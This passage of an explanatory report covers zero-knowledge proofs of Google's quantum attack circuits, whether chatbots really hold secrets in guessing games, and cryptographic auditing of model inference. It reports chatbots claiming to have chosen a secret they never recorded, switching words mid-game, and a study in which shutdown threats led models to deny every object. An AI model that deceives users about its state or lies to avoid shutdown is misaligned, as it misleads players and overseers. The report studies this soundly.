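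The guarantee is much weaker for rarer errors. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes with probability 0.999^9024, or about 1 in 8,300. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, point out that adding operations with no effect gives a circuit a new set of tests, so someone could expect to find a version that passes after thousands of such changes. Long and Pender's team therefore also tested its own circuits on inputs that didn't depend on the circuit. This limitation barely weakens Google's claim, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a small share of wrong answers.

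### From one addition to the whole attack

The proof covers only one part of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. It certifies that one circuit for this step uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and that the other uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues use these figures to calculate the resources needed for the whole attack.

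Shor's algorithm multiplies two points by 256-bit numbers. Handling 16 bits at a time takes 2 × 256/16 = 32 additions. Known shortcuts remove four of them, which leaves 28. Each addition also needs three searches through a table of 2^16 points, at a cost of about 3 × 2^16 = 196,608 Toffoli gates. The total for the circuit with fewer qubits is therefore

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates.

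For the other circuit, the same formula gives about 64 million. Adding 16 qubits for the table searches brings the totals to 1,191 and 1,441 qubits. All four figures are within the limits Google announced.

The formula relies on published methods and is probably right, but the proof doesn't certify it. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* notes that a mistake elsewhere in the attack would go unnoticed. The consultancy also finds that the paper doesn't fully explain how errors in the 28 additions combine. If each addition independently failed 1% of the time, at least one would fail in about a quarter of runs, and an attacker could try again. But errors in a quantum computation can combine in more complicated ways. The figures for physical qubits and minutes depend on further assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale.

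### A valid proof of a false claim

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof with better numbers. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares them:

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
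| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The firm's result came from flaws that Keegan Ryan, who did the work, had found in Google's program, not from a breakthrough in quantum computing. One flaw let a specially prepared file use Toffoli gates without the program counting them. Another let a "circuit" perform steps that no quantum circuit can, such as erasing a bit without keeping enough information to restore it. His file actually used about six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it.

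The proof passed Google's original checks because it was valid. SP1 had correctly certified that the program ran on some file and accepted it. The mistake was in the relation, the public test that a file must pass. Readers thought only working quantum circuits within the stated limits could pass, but Ryan's file passed too. An extractor could have recovered that file from him, so by the formal definition he had proved knowledge of a witness, though a useless one.

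A claim of zero Toffoli gates was obviously suspicious. A forger who claimed two million would have appeared to have a slightly better circuit, and Trail of Bits says nobody could have told the forgery from a real improvement by examining the proof. Until Google repaired the program, readers who believed the company's figures were relying on its reputation more than they may have realised.

Google responded quickly. On 15 April, Babbush and colleagues posted a revised version with a note that it fixed a bug affecting the proof's soundness. Trail of Bits said that the scientific claims were unaffected. The revision also changed how the program hashes a circuit, so the published hashes changed. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same, but a reader who can't see the circuits can't confirm this from the two sets of hashes.

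Ryan could find the flaws because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for making proofs. In the firm's view, zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from the scientists to programming languages, compilers and proof systems, rather than removing the need for it. The patch removes the known flaws but doesn't show that there are no others. A formal proof that the program accepts only genuine circuits would give a verifier better grounds for confidence. Even then, Google's zero-knowledge proof would be reliable only for a limited time, because its last layer relies on elliptic curves and the quantum computers Google warns about could forge it.

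### The secret comes out anyway

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published circuits of nearly the same size. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, explains their design, provides the code and reports tests on 10,000 random inputs. His figures for one point addition are close to the limits in Google's proof:

| | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
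|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days from Google's announcement to the reproduction. Since then, anyone who doubts that such small circuits exist can examine one. Schrottenloher's work doesn't show that Google had its own circuits in March. The evidence for that is still the repaired proof and the word of Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who devised the improved method. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, says the key ideas are the same in both sets of circuits.

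Others soon tried to improve on Google's circuits. Long and colleagues describe ECDSA.Fail, a public contest in which people and AI agents compete to reduce the resources needed for the same subroutine. It drew more than a hundred participants in its first eight weeks. One circuit from the contest uses 1,419 qubits and about 1.36 million Toffoli gates, roughly a third fewer gates than the limit for Google's low-gate circuit, though the two groups count resources differently. The circuit passed 100,000 fresh random tests, but Long and colleagues can name valid inputs that exceed limits built into its design.

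### What the announcement gave away

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the statement Google proved revealed two features of their circuit design, both common in earlier work. Its limits on the circuit's size gave further clues. Trail of Bits worked out that a well-known method for the hardest step would need about 512 extra qubits to stay reversible. A circuit as small as Google's had to avoid using them somehow, so a competitor could conclude which problem to work on.

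Gidney lists three ways that announcing a secret can backfire. The announcement attracts attention, which in a field as small as quantum computing might multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Those people also learn that a solution exists, so they needn't worry about wasting their time. Finally, criminals and governments learn whom to threaten if they want the answer.

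It is hard to know how much difference the announcement made here. A paper by Han Luo and colleagues on a related method came out within days of Google's, probably too soon to have been a response. Google had also published the central idea itself four months before the announcement, in a paper on a different algorithm that described a way to multiply with fewer qubits. Multiplication is the part of adding points that takes the most resources. Gidney says his team didn't expect the secret to last the year.

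Anthropic's ledger reveals less about any particular secret. An attacker can work out from the November totals that maintainers know of about 4,500 flaws for which Anthropic has seen no patch, but the ledger doesn't identify which of the 680 affected projects contain them. He also learns that searching with a capable AI model is likely to be worthwhile, but he could have learned that from the company's announcements alone.

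### Withholding or publishing

The argument for withholding a secret is strongest when attackers could use it immediately and a fix is coming. Both are true of many flaws in Anthropic's ledger. The embargo gives maintainers time to release a patch. The details then come out, and the public can check the claim.

Babbush and colleagues argue that the same principle covers their circuits. Researchers commonly wait longer to publish flaws that are hard to fix, and elliptic-curve keys protect web traffic, passports and messaging as well as cryptocurrencies. Saying nothing would also have been dangerous, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing their keys. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that publishing estimates without evidence can also damage a currency, since its value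 depends on public confidence. Google discussed the matter with the US government and urged other researchers to publish proofs in the same way.

Symbolic Software accepts that Google had good reasons but worries about the precedent. Other researchers can improve or refute a published circuit, but with a proof they can only check a claim that somebody else has framed. Less careful groups might use the same method to avoid scrutiny. The firm nevertheless advised its clients to build new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography. If the warning is premature, they will have spent some money unnecessarily, but if they wait too long, they may lose data and keys they can't recover.

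Trail of Bits adds that embargoes are useful partly because they end. The details are currently published about 30 days after a patch, and a zero-knowledge proof doesn't replace publishing them. With elliptic curves, no single patch could start that wait.

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but now thinks the benefits are negligible. "We should just publish openly," he writes. He seems to be right about this secret, since two months of secrecy kept the circuits from attackers who had no machine to run them on. A secret that nobody had already partly published might last longer, although Gidney doubts it would last long once people knew it existed.

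## When a chatbot says it has chosen a secret, is there one?

A company that announces a secret usually has a file containing it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of a number may have no such record. Whether it does depends partly on where, if anywhere, a chatbot could store a number.

Chatbots run on language models, which calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When the user sends another message, the system feeds the model the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes this growing text as the model's "working memory".

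### Places to keep a number

Kocakir and Ugurdag go through the places where a chatbot could store a secret number for the length of a game:

| Place | Could it hold the number? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights (the settings it learned in training) | Not a number chosen during the game, because all users share the weights and a conversation doesn't change them |
| The visible transcript | Yes, but the player can read it |
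| Cached computation | No, because it adds nothing to the text it came from |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, if the system keeps it between turns and the model writes the number there |
| Long-term memory | Poorly, because the user can inspect it and it is meant for facts about the user |

If a model prints "I've picked a number" and nothing else, its cache can't contain a choice made in that particular game. To save time, the cache stores intermediate results for the tokens the system has already processed, and these results depend only on the weights and the text so far. The only random step is drawing a token, so every conversation with the same text leaves the same results in the cache.

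*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested this with two openly available models. Each model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly, followed by the fixed reply "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten. In another version, the instructions told the model that its secret choice was option 8. It then assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9%, which shows that the models could reliably recall a secret that was in their text.

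A chatbot can store a secret in the hidden reasoning that many models write before they reply, but chat systems have often deleted this reasoning after each turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) records what can happen then. In its example, Google's Gemini 3 hosted the word-guessing game Hangman in an interface that showed summaries of the model's reasoning. In the first turn, the model chose "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word had an A, the model chose "JUNGLE" instead and answered no.

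Some newer systems keep the reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its programming interface now keeps all of it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. For older Claude models, it keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. OpenAI lets developers pass the available reasoning from earlier turns into the next one, on models that support it. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether ChatGPT Voice keeps any earlier reasoning.

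Even when the system keeps the model's reasoning, the number may not be in it. Claude can skip the reasoning step for a simple request such as "think of a number." A developer who switches models mid-game can also lose the number, because the system drops any reasoning the new model can't read.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers receive the chatbot's reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each message. A developer may therefore hold an encrypted record made before the first guess, which resembles a commitment. But Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning, so neither the developer nor the player can check the record against the number the chatbot names at the end.

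### A theorem and its missing assumption

Baldelli and colleagues prove a theorem about chatbots that have only the visible transcript. They define a public-only agent as one whose reply depends on nothing but the public history, the new message and some fresh randomness. They then consider two properties that a good host should have:

- Hidden-state consistency: for some fixed secret, every reply is the one the rules require.
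- Public underdetermination: until the rules of the game settle the secret, the history leaves at least two secrets possible.

The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both. The proof, applied to Bulls-and-Cows, goes as follows:

1. Suppose the host has scored the guess 12385 as +4. The numbers 12345 and 62385 both fit this history.
2. The player guesses 12345. The rules require +5 if the secret is 12345 and +3 if it is 62385.
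3. The host sees the same history and the same guess in both cases, so it gives each possible reply with the same probability in both.
4. It would have to say +5 with certainty in one case and +3 with certainty in the other, which is impossible.

A very simple host is a counterexample to this argument. Suppose a programmer writes a host that always uses the number 12345. It needs only the latest guess to work out the right score, so it is a public-only agent. Its replies always fit one fixed secret. A player who doesn't know the program still has 24 possible numbers after the first score, so the history doesn't determine the secret.

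The problem is in step 3 of the proof, which compares a case where this host's secret is 12345 with one where it is 62385. The second case never arises for this host. To be consistent, a host only has to give replies that fit some fixed secret, but the proof assumes that the same host must be able to reply correctly for every secret that fits the history.

A host can vary its number from game to game without keeping private notes by hashing the player's opening message and converting the hash into a legal number. The opening message stays in the transcript, so the host can recompute the number on every turn. But anyone who knows the method can compute it too, and a player who repeats her opening message will get the same number.

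Researchers have trained language models to hold secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes "Taboo" models that learn one word in training and give hints about it without saying it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) uses twenty copies of a model, each trained to keep a different word secret. The words are in the weights, so these models can hold a secret that appears nowhere in the conversation.

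The theorem is correct if we also assume that the host draws its secret at random during the game and that the transcript doesn't record the result. The host's next reply then can't depend on which of the remaining numbers it drew, although the correct score does. In the example, 24 numbers are still possible when the player guesses 12345, and 15 of them require a score of +3. A host that has lost track of its number does best by answering +3, which is right 62.5% of the time.

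The superposition host picks a new consistent number for every reply, so it would give the score required by the original number only about 45% of the time (1² + 4² + 4² + 15², divided by 24²). As Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, a host without private memory can still give answers that are consistent with each other. However, it can't make them follow from a random choice it didn't record.

Many models' secrets fall between hard-wired and random, because each model tends to pick the same words repeatedly. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their Hangman words, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B most often named "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B most often named "python". Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 favoured "elephant" and "apple".

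A model that picks "planet" anew on every turn doesn't need to store it between turns. If it did so independently on 90% of turns, it would use "planet" on all five turns in 59% of five-turn games. But as a model becomes more consistent in this way, its word becomes easier to guess, because a player who has played with it before can start with "planet".

### Copying the conversation

An ordinary player sees each game only once, so she can't distinguish a committed host from a superposition host. Researchers can copy a conversation and continue it in several ways, and Baldelli and colleagues did this to test whether a model's answers pointed to the same secret.

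A program played four turns against each model, and the researchers then copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the secret the model had revealed, and all were meant to fit the game so far. A model passed if it said yes to the secret it had revealed and no to the other four, provided it hadn't already leaked the secret during the game.

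The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model, memory system and task. The tasks were Hangman and a diagnosis exercise in which the model had to play a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the range of pass rates across two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3:

| Kind of host | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Model with one of four retrieval memories | 0–14% | 0–50% |
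| Model that keeps all its reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Best design with a private notebook | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The plain models did about as well on Hangman as guessing would allow. A host that has no word in mind and says yes to each candidate independently with probability p passes with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which is at most about 8%. GPT-OSS 120B did better than this on the diagnosis task, perhaps because it often favoured the same illness, sarcoidosis.

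Retrieval memory systems save facts from a conversation and look them up later. They helped little in Hangman because they mostly saved what the player had said, such as which letters she had guessed, and the host's secret word was never in the conversation.

The best design used a separate step after every reply to rewrite a short private notebook. When Qwen3 32B could instead decide when to write, its pass rate on Hangman fell from 92% to 12%. A model therefore has to write the secret down, as well as have somewhere to keep it. The notebooks usually stayed under 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text.

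Models failed in four ways. Some leaked the secret before the test. Qwen3 32B often leaked its secret illness in the diagnosis task, which probably explains some of its low scores there even with a notebook. Some models confirmed the word they had revealed but also confirmed another, as GPT-OSS 120B often did in Hangman. Others rejected the word they had revealed and confirmed a different one. Some rejected every candidate, which was the usual failure of GPT-OSS 20B.

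These failures matter outside games. A medical student could spend a whole session questioning a simulated patient whose answers aren't based on any one illness, and might learn the wrong lesson without noticing.

A pass doesn't prove that the model chose a secret for this game, because a model hard-wired to use "planet" would pass every time. The notebook designs provide better evidence, because the researchers can open the notebook and read the word.

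Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a simpler test with 17 models. In each new conversation, they told the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number. They ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model always has exactly one number and answers truthfully, the shares of yes answers for the ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the models, they added up to less than 0.05 because those models nearly always said no. But a total close to 1 wouldn't show that a model had a number, since the superposition host would reach it too.

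### Denying every object

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) looked for deception by copying conversations. They told models to choose one object from a short list, such as four fruits, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After a few questions, they made a copy of the conversation for each object still possible and asked in each copy whether that object was the chosen one. They classed a game as deceptive if the model said no in every copy.

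Each model played 300 games under each of three conditions, and the table shows the share classed as deceptive:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The model loses if the player identifies the object | 0% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| The system will shut down a model that loses | 0% | 26.72% | 42% |

In the tests where models scored perfectly without a penalty, the instructions made them write down their selected object on every turn, so the choice was in the text they later received. Because these models weren't relying on hidden memory, their scores are compatible with the Hangman results and agree with what Shkolnikov found when the choice was in the text.

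Denying every object shows that a threat changed the models' answers, but it less clearly shows that they were lying about an object they still held. In each copy, a model could have switched to a different object and then truthfully denied the one in the question. Distinguishing lying from switching would require comparing the object the model wrote down before the copying with the one it wrote down in each copy, but the measure of deception uses only the yes-or-no answers.

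### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

The game in which ChatGPT Voice rejected 73685, the only number its answers had left possible, was one of the five that Kocakir and Ugurdag played. Each game took place in a new chat, in Turkish. A laptop read the guesses aloud to a phone, and the experimenter typed in the scores that ChatGPT spoke. It said in every game that it had picked a number, and in every game it contradicted itself:

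| Game | First contradiction | Numbers left just before it | Number named at the end | Answers that number contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | 12450 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | 46780 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | 63751 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | 34785 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | None: it said it had forgotten | – |

Until the first contradiction, the consistent set shrank about as fast as it does with an honest host, so the early answers gave no sign of a problem. In game 5, however, ChatGPT gave the score +1−3 five times in a row, which suggests that it was repeating itself instead of scoring the guesses.

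Kocakir and Ugurdag compared the games with simulated hosts that follow the record on only some turns. A host that follows it on about 30% of turns matched the games best, and rates up to about 60% were plausible. A host that followed it on 80% of turns would have only a 1.3% chance of contradicting itself in all five games.

A model can also contradict itself because it scores badly, even when it has been told the secret. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions per game comparing a hidden object with other objects, and it avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When they told it at every step what the object was, the figure rose only to 21%. But the four numbers that ChatGPT Voice named at the end matched so few of its scores that it clearly hadn't based its answers on them.

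The study covers only five games, played on one account on one day. The experimenter recorded no misheard guesses, and the transcripts are public, so readers can check the scores. ChatGPT's memory feature was on, so earlier games could in principle have affected later ones. The results may not apply to text chatbots that keep their reasoning. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest a larger study that would add the copying test and compare the same game with and without their proposed remedy.

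### Commit-Score-Reveal

The remedy, Commit-Score-Reveal, takes both the secret and the scoring away from the language model:

1. A server draws the number and a 128-bit salt at random. It stores them in a record that nobody can change and that the model can't read during the game.
2. The server hashes the salt and number together. The chatbot announces that it has locked a number and gives the first eight characters of the hash, and the app can show the full hash.
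3. The player makes a guess. In a spoken game, the chatbot reads the digits back to her.
4. The chatbot passes the guess to the server, which calculates the score with ordinary code. The chatbot only reads the score out.
5. When the player wins or gives up, the server releases the number and salt. Her app hashes them and checks that the result matches the hash from step 2.

Kocakir and Ugurdag say developers can build this with the existing features that let chatbots call outside programs. The player can't talk the model into revealing the number, because the model doesn't have it. She should rescore her own guesses at the end, since the chatbot could still misreport a score that the server calculated correctly.

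The full hash matters because its first eight hexadecimal characters have only about 4.3 billion possible values. If the player has noted only those, a dishonest operator could pick a different number at the end and try salts until the first eight characters match. At a million hashes a second, this would take about 72 minutes on average.

A simpler method puts the number in a hidden instruction at the start of the conversation, where the model can see it on every turn. However, the model still has to score the guesses itself and may reveal the number if the player asks cleverly, and the player can't check the number afterwards. Kocakir and Ugurdag think a chatbot with no hidden storage at all should say so before the first guess and offer to be the guesser instead.

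Some chatbots offer to provide a hash themselves. After Gemini 3 admitted that its Hangman word wasn't written anywhere in the conversation, it proposed starting again and printing a hash of the next word. Without a tool to calculate it, the hash would probably be useless, because the calculation is so long that a model writing the hash one token at a time is much more likely to produce a string that only looks like one. Almost certainly no word would match that string, so it wouldn't commit the chatbot to any word.

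Even a correct salted hash wouldn't solve the memory problem. On the next turn the model would have only the hash, which would hide the word from the model as well as from the player. The host would still have to store the word and the salt somewhere.

### Many possible hosts, or one settled answer?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used Twenty Questions to argue that a chatbot doesn't commit to an object. In their view, all the objects that fit its earlier answers remain "in superposition", and each new answer rules some of them out. Their evidence is a test that works on any chatbot that lets users regenerate its last reply. The user gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the answer several times. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this test into a classroom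 tool that lets students rewind and replay a game.

Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily avoid this by recording an object in a hidden monologue or in coded form in the visible conversation. Their claim concerns chatbots that do neither.

One could object that a chatbot can have a number without having written it down. The weights and the transcript determine how likely the model is to give each answer to each question. If it would almost certainly name 7 when asked for its number, perhaps 7 is its number. This resembles the view that knowing something means being able to answer questions about it. By that standard, the models trained to keep one word clearly have a secret.

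Huang and colleagues' results give this view some support. With the randomness of its replies turned down, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to the number 7 in 89.5% of conversations, to 6 in 8.5%, to 8 in 0.5%, and never to any other number. This is close to how a host with 7 in mind would behave.

Other results from the same model count against it. At the normal level of randomness, when the range was 1 to 3, the three shares of yes answers added up to 2.18, so the model must have been able to say yes to more than one number. According to Shkolnikov, asking about the secret can also change which answer the model is most likely to give, because the question becomes part of the text it processes. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the answers drifted when the question came at different points in the game, and the drift almost disappeared when the choice was in the text.

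It seems best to treat a settled disposition as a secret only if the model's different answers agree on it. The number it would name, the numbers it would confirm and the scores it gives should all fit the same value throughout the game. The copying test measures roughly this, and plain models mostly fail it. They also don't maintain the superposition that Shanahan and colleagues describe, since a host that kept track of every possibility would never contradict itself as ChatGPT Voice did.

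A model with a strong enough favourite number could pass. If it always used 7, its answers would follow from a definite number, and a player who didn't know about the habit might never notice anything wrong. But it would still mislead her by saying "I've just thought of a number", because the number would have been 7 before she opened the conversation.

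## Can claims about a trained model's hidden state be audited?

If a model always picks 7, the habit is somewhere in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can look for it. Many companies keep their weights private, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies tell them. A company might make claims about a computation, such as "the model we committed to last month wrote this reply" or "our model scores at least 80% on this test", or about the model's knowledge or goals, such as "it knows the user's gender" or "it has no hidden goals". Companies can now prove claims about computations for some large models. Claims about knowledge and goals are harder to prove, because people would first have to agree on a test for them.

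### Proving what a model computed

Inference means running a trained model on an input. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the public statement in a zero-knowledge proof of inference consists of the model's architecture, the input, the output and a commitment to the weights. The secret is the weights and whatever else the owner needs to open the commitment.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, 2 and 3, and that it multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. The owner uses Pedersen commitments in the earlier small group, with g = 2, h = 3 and remainders after division by 23.

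1. He commits to the weight 2 with r = 1 and to the weight 3 with r = 2. He publishes 2² × 3¹ = 12 and 2³ × 3² = 72, which leaves 3.
2. A user sends the inputs 1 and 2, and he replies with the output, 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8.
3. The user raises each commitment to the power of its input and multiplies the results. She gets 12¹ × 3² = 108, which leaves 16. Since multiplying commitments adds their values, 16 is a commitment to the correct output.
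4. She removes the claimed output by dividing 16 by 2⁸, which leaves 3. The result is 13, because 3 × 13 = 39 leaves 16. If the output really is 8, the owner knows which power of 3 gives 13. It is the fifth, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.
5. He proves with Schnorr's protocol that he knows this exponent.

In a group of realistic size, he couldn't do the same for an output of 7, because he would then know two openings of one commitment. The user learns that the first weight plus twice the second is 8, and she learns nothing more from the proof. But if she next sends the inputs 1 and 0, the output is the first weight, and she can work out the second.

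*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how such proofs work for language models. Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a whole table to a claim about one number, which depends on every entry and on random challenges from the verifier. An owner who changed even one entry would almost certainly get that number wrong. For steps that aren't sums and products, such as exponentials, the owner proves that each input and its result appear together in a public table. The verifier starts from the output and works back through the layers until only claims about the input and the committed weights remain.

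### A model made of whole numbers

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but language models normally run on rounded decimals. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that the same prompt can give slightly different results depending on the software and on how many requests the chip handles together. If one token changes, so does everything the model writes after it. The company therefore has to define a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and run that version for its users.

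Working with remainders could also let a dishonest owner pass off one number as another. If the prime is 23, for example, 25 and 2 have the same remainder. Solberg's prime is about 2³¹, and some sums inside the model can reach 2³⁰. The proof therefore has to include limits that keep every result below the prime.

The conversion also makes the model somewhat less accurate. The whole-number version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Converting two Qwen3 models lowered their scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so users also need to know how much that version differs from the original.

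Proofs of language-model inference have improved quickly. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, targeted small models, and Solberg reports that their system proved a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. zkLLM, from 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives measurements of zkLLM on a smaller model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its main figures, which the table compares with those for zkLLM and for Solberg's system, Sable:

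| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them used for each token |
| Proving time | 388 seconds for one run | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17–21 seconds |
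| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

The two newer systems, Sable and FlashProve, each ran on a single graphics processor. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. About 19,000 Sable proofs would leak enough information to reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Its overhead was about 72 times that of running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

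Even the claim "this model wrote this reply" can mean different things. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next one after a given text. Another setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random draws that chatbots normally use to choose tokens, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete, shorter reply. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random draws and the stopping rule.

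The software may also differ from the published method. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Even a small mismatch of this kind can matter a lot, as Google's circuit checker showed.

If full proofs are impractical, a company could use sampling. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a run and opens only those along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. But the openings reveal some of the weights, and an error off that path goes undetected.

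### A test chosen after the commitment

A company can get a high score on a test it has seen by training the model on the answers. Liang and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which results are acceptable.
2. The owner commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The owner runs the committed model on them and proves the result in zero knowledge.

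The result can be the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. For example, a company might claim to have adapted a model to biomedical papers. In published work that Liang and colleagues cite, such training reduced the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The model's uncertainty fell from that of choosing among about 3.7 equally likely tokens (e^1.32) to that of choosing among about 2.7 (e^0.99). An auditor might therefore accept the company's claim if the loss is at most 1.1. An auditor can also use the same protocol to compare the model's losses on texts about two groups of people, or to check for an unusually low loss on a private document, which would suggest that the model had memorised it.

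Liang and colleagues report that, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a 512-token text, the commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds, the proof 41 to 59 seconds and the check under half a second. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof takes 131 seconds. They calculated these times by timing each operation separately on synthetic data and adding the results, so a complete audit might take longer.

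Proving that a company trained a model in a particular way takes much longer. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At three minutes a step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take three weeks.

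A certificate of this kind applies only to the texts in the audit, and the auditor needs new texts for the next model. It also doesn't show that the model is as substantial as its architecture suggests. An owner could declare a network of 64 layers and choose weights that make most layers pass their input through unchanged. The full title of *Hollow-LLM Attack* refers to such "computationally trivial weights". A buyer paying for a large model would then receive valid proofs from one that was effectively small.

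### Is the committed model the one in use?

A company could commit to a well-behaved model, prove its test scores and then use a different model to answer its customers. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company is running.

Proofs for individual replies solve part of this problem. If a reply comes with a proof that uses the same commitment as the audit, the reply came from the audited weights. Everyone must see the same commitment, or the company could show one to auditors and another to customers. A reply without a proof could have come from any model.

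Since proofs are expensive, a company might offer them only on request. Suppose it uses a model other than the audited one for 1% of its replies, and an auditor asks for proofs of 500 replies picked at random after customers have received them. The chance that at least one of the 500 came from the other model is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. At FlashProve's usual overhead, proving one reply in a hundred would add about 72% to the company's computing costs. The auditor has to pick from all the replies, because otherwise the company could use the audited model only for customers who seem likely to check.

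A proof of inference also does not cover the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks some replies or a program that acts on them. A lender could prove that the audited model recommended a loan, then let a different model make the decision.

Hardware attestation can cover some of these gaps. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips now offer it. The attested software could include the filter as well as the model, and it could check the weights against the audited commitment. A customer could also encrypt her request so that only the attested machine has the key to read it. The chip doesn't have to prove every calculation, so this takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. But the customer has to trust the hardware, and an attestation covers only one machine, while the company may have thousands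 of others.

### What would a proof about knowledge prove?

A zero-knowledge proof needs a public test for the secret, such as the scoring rule in Bulls-and-Cows. For a claim like "the model knows that the user is a woman", nobody has agreed which weights or activations (the intermediate numbers a model calculates) would count as knowing it.

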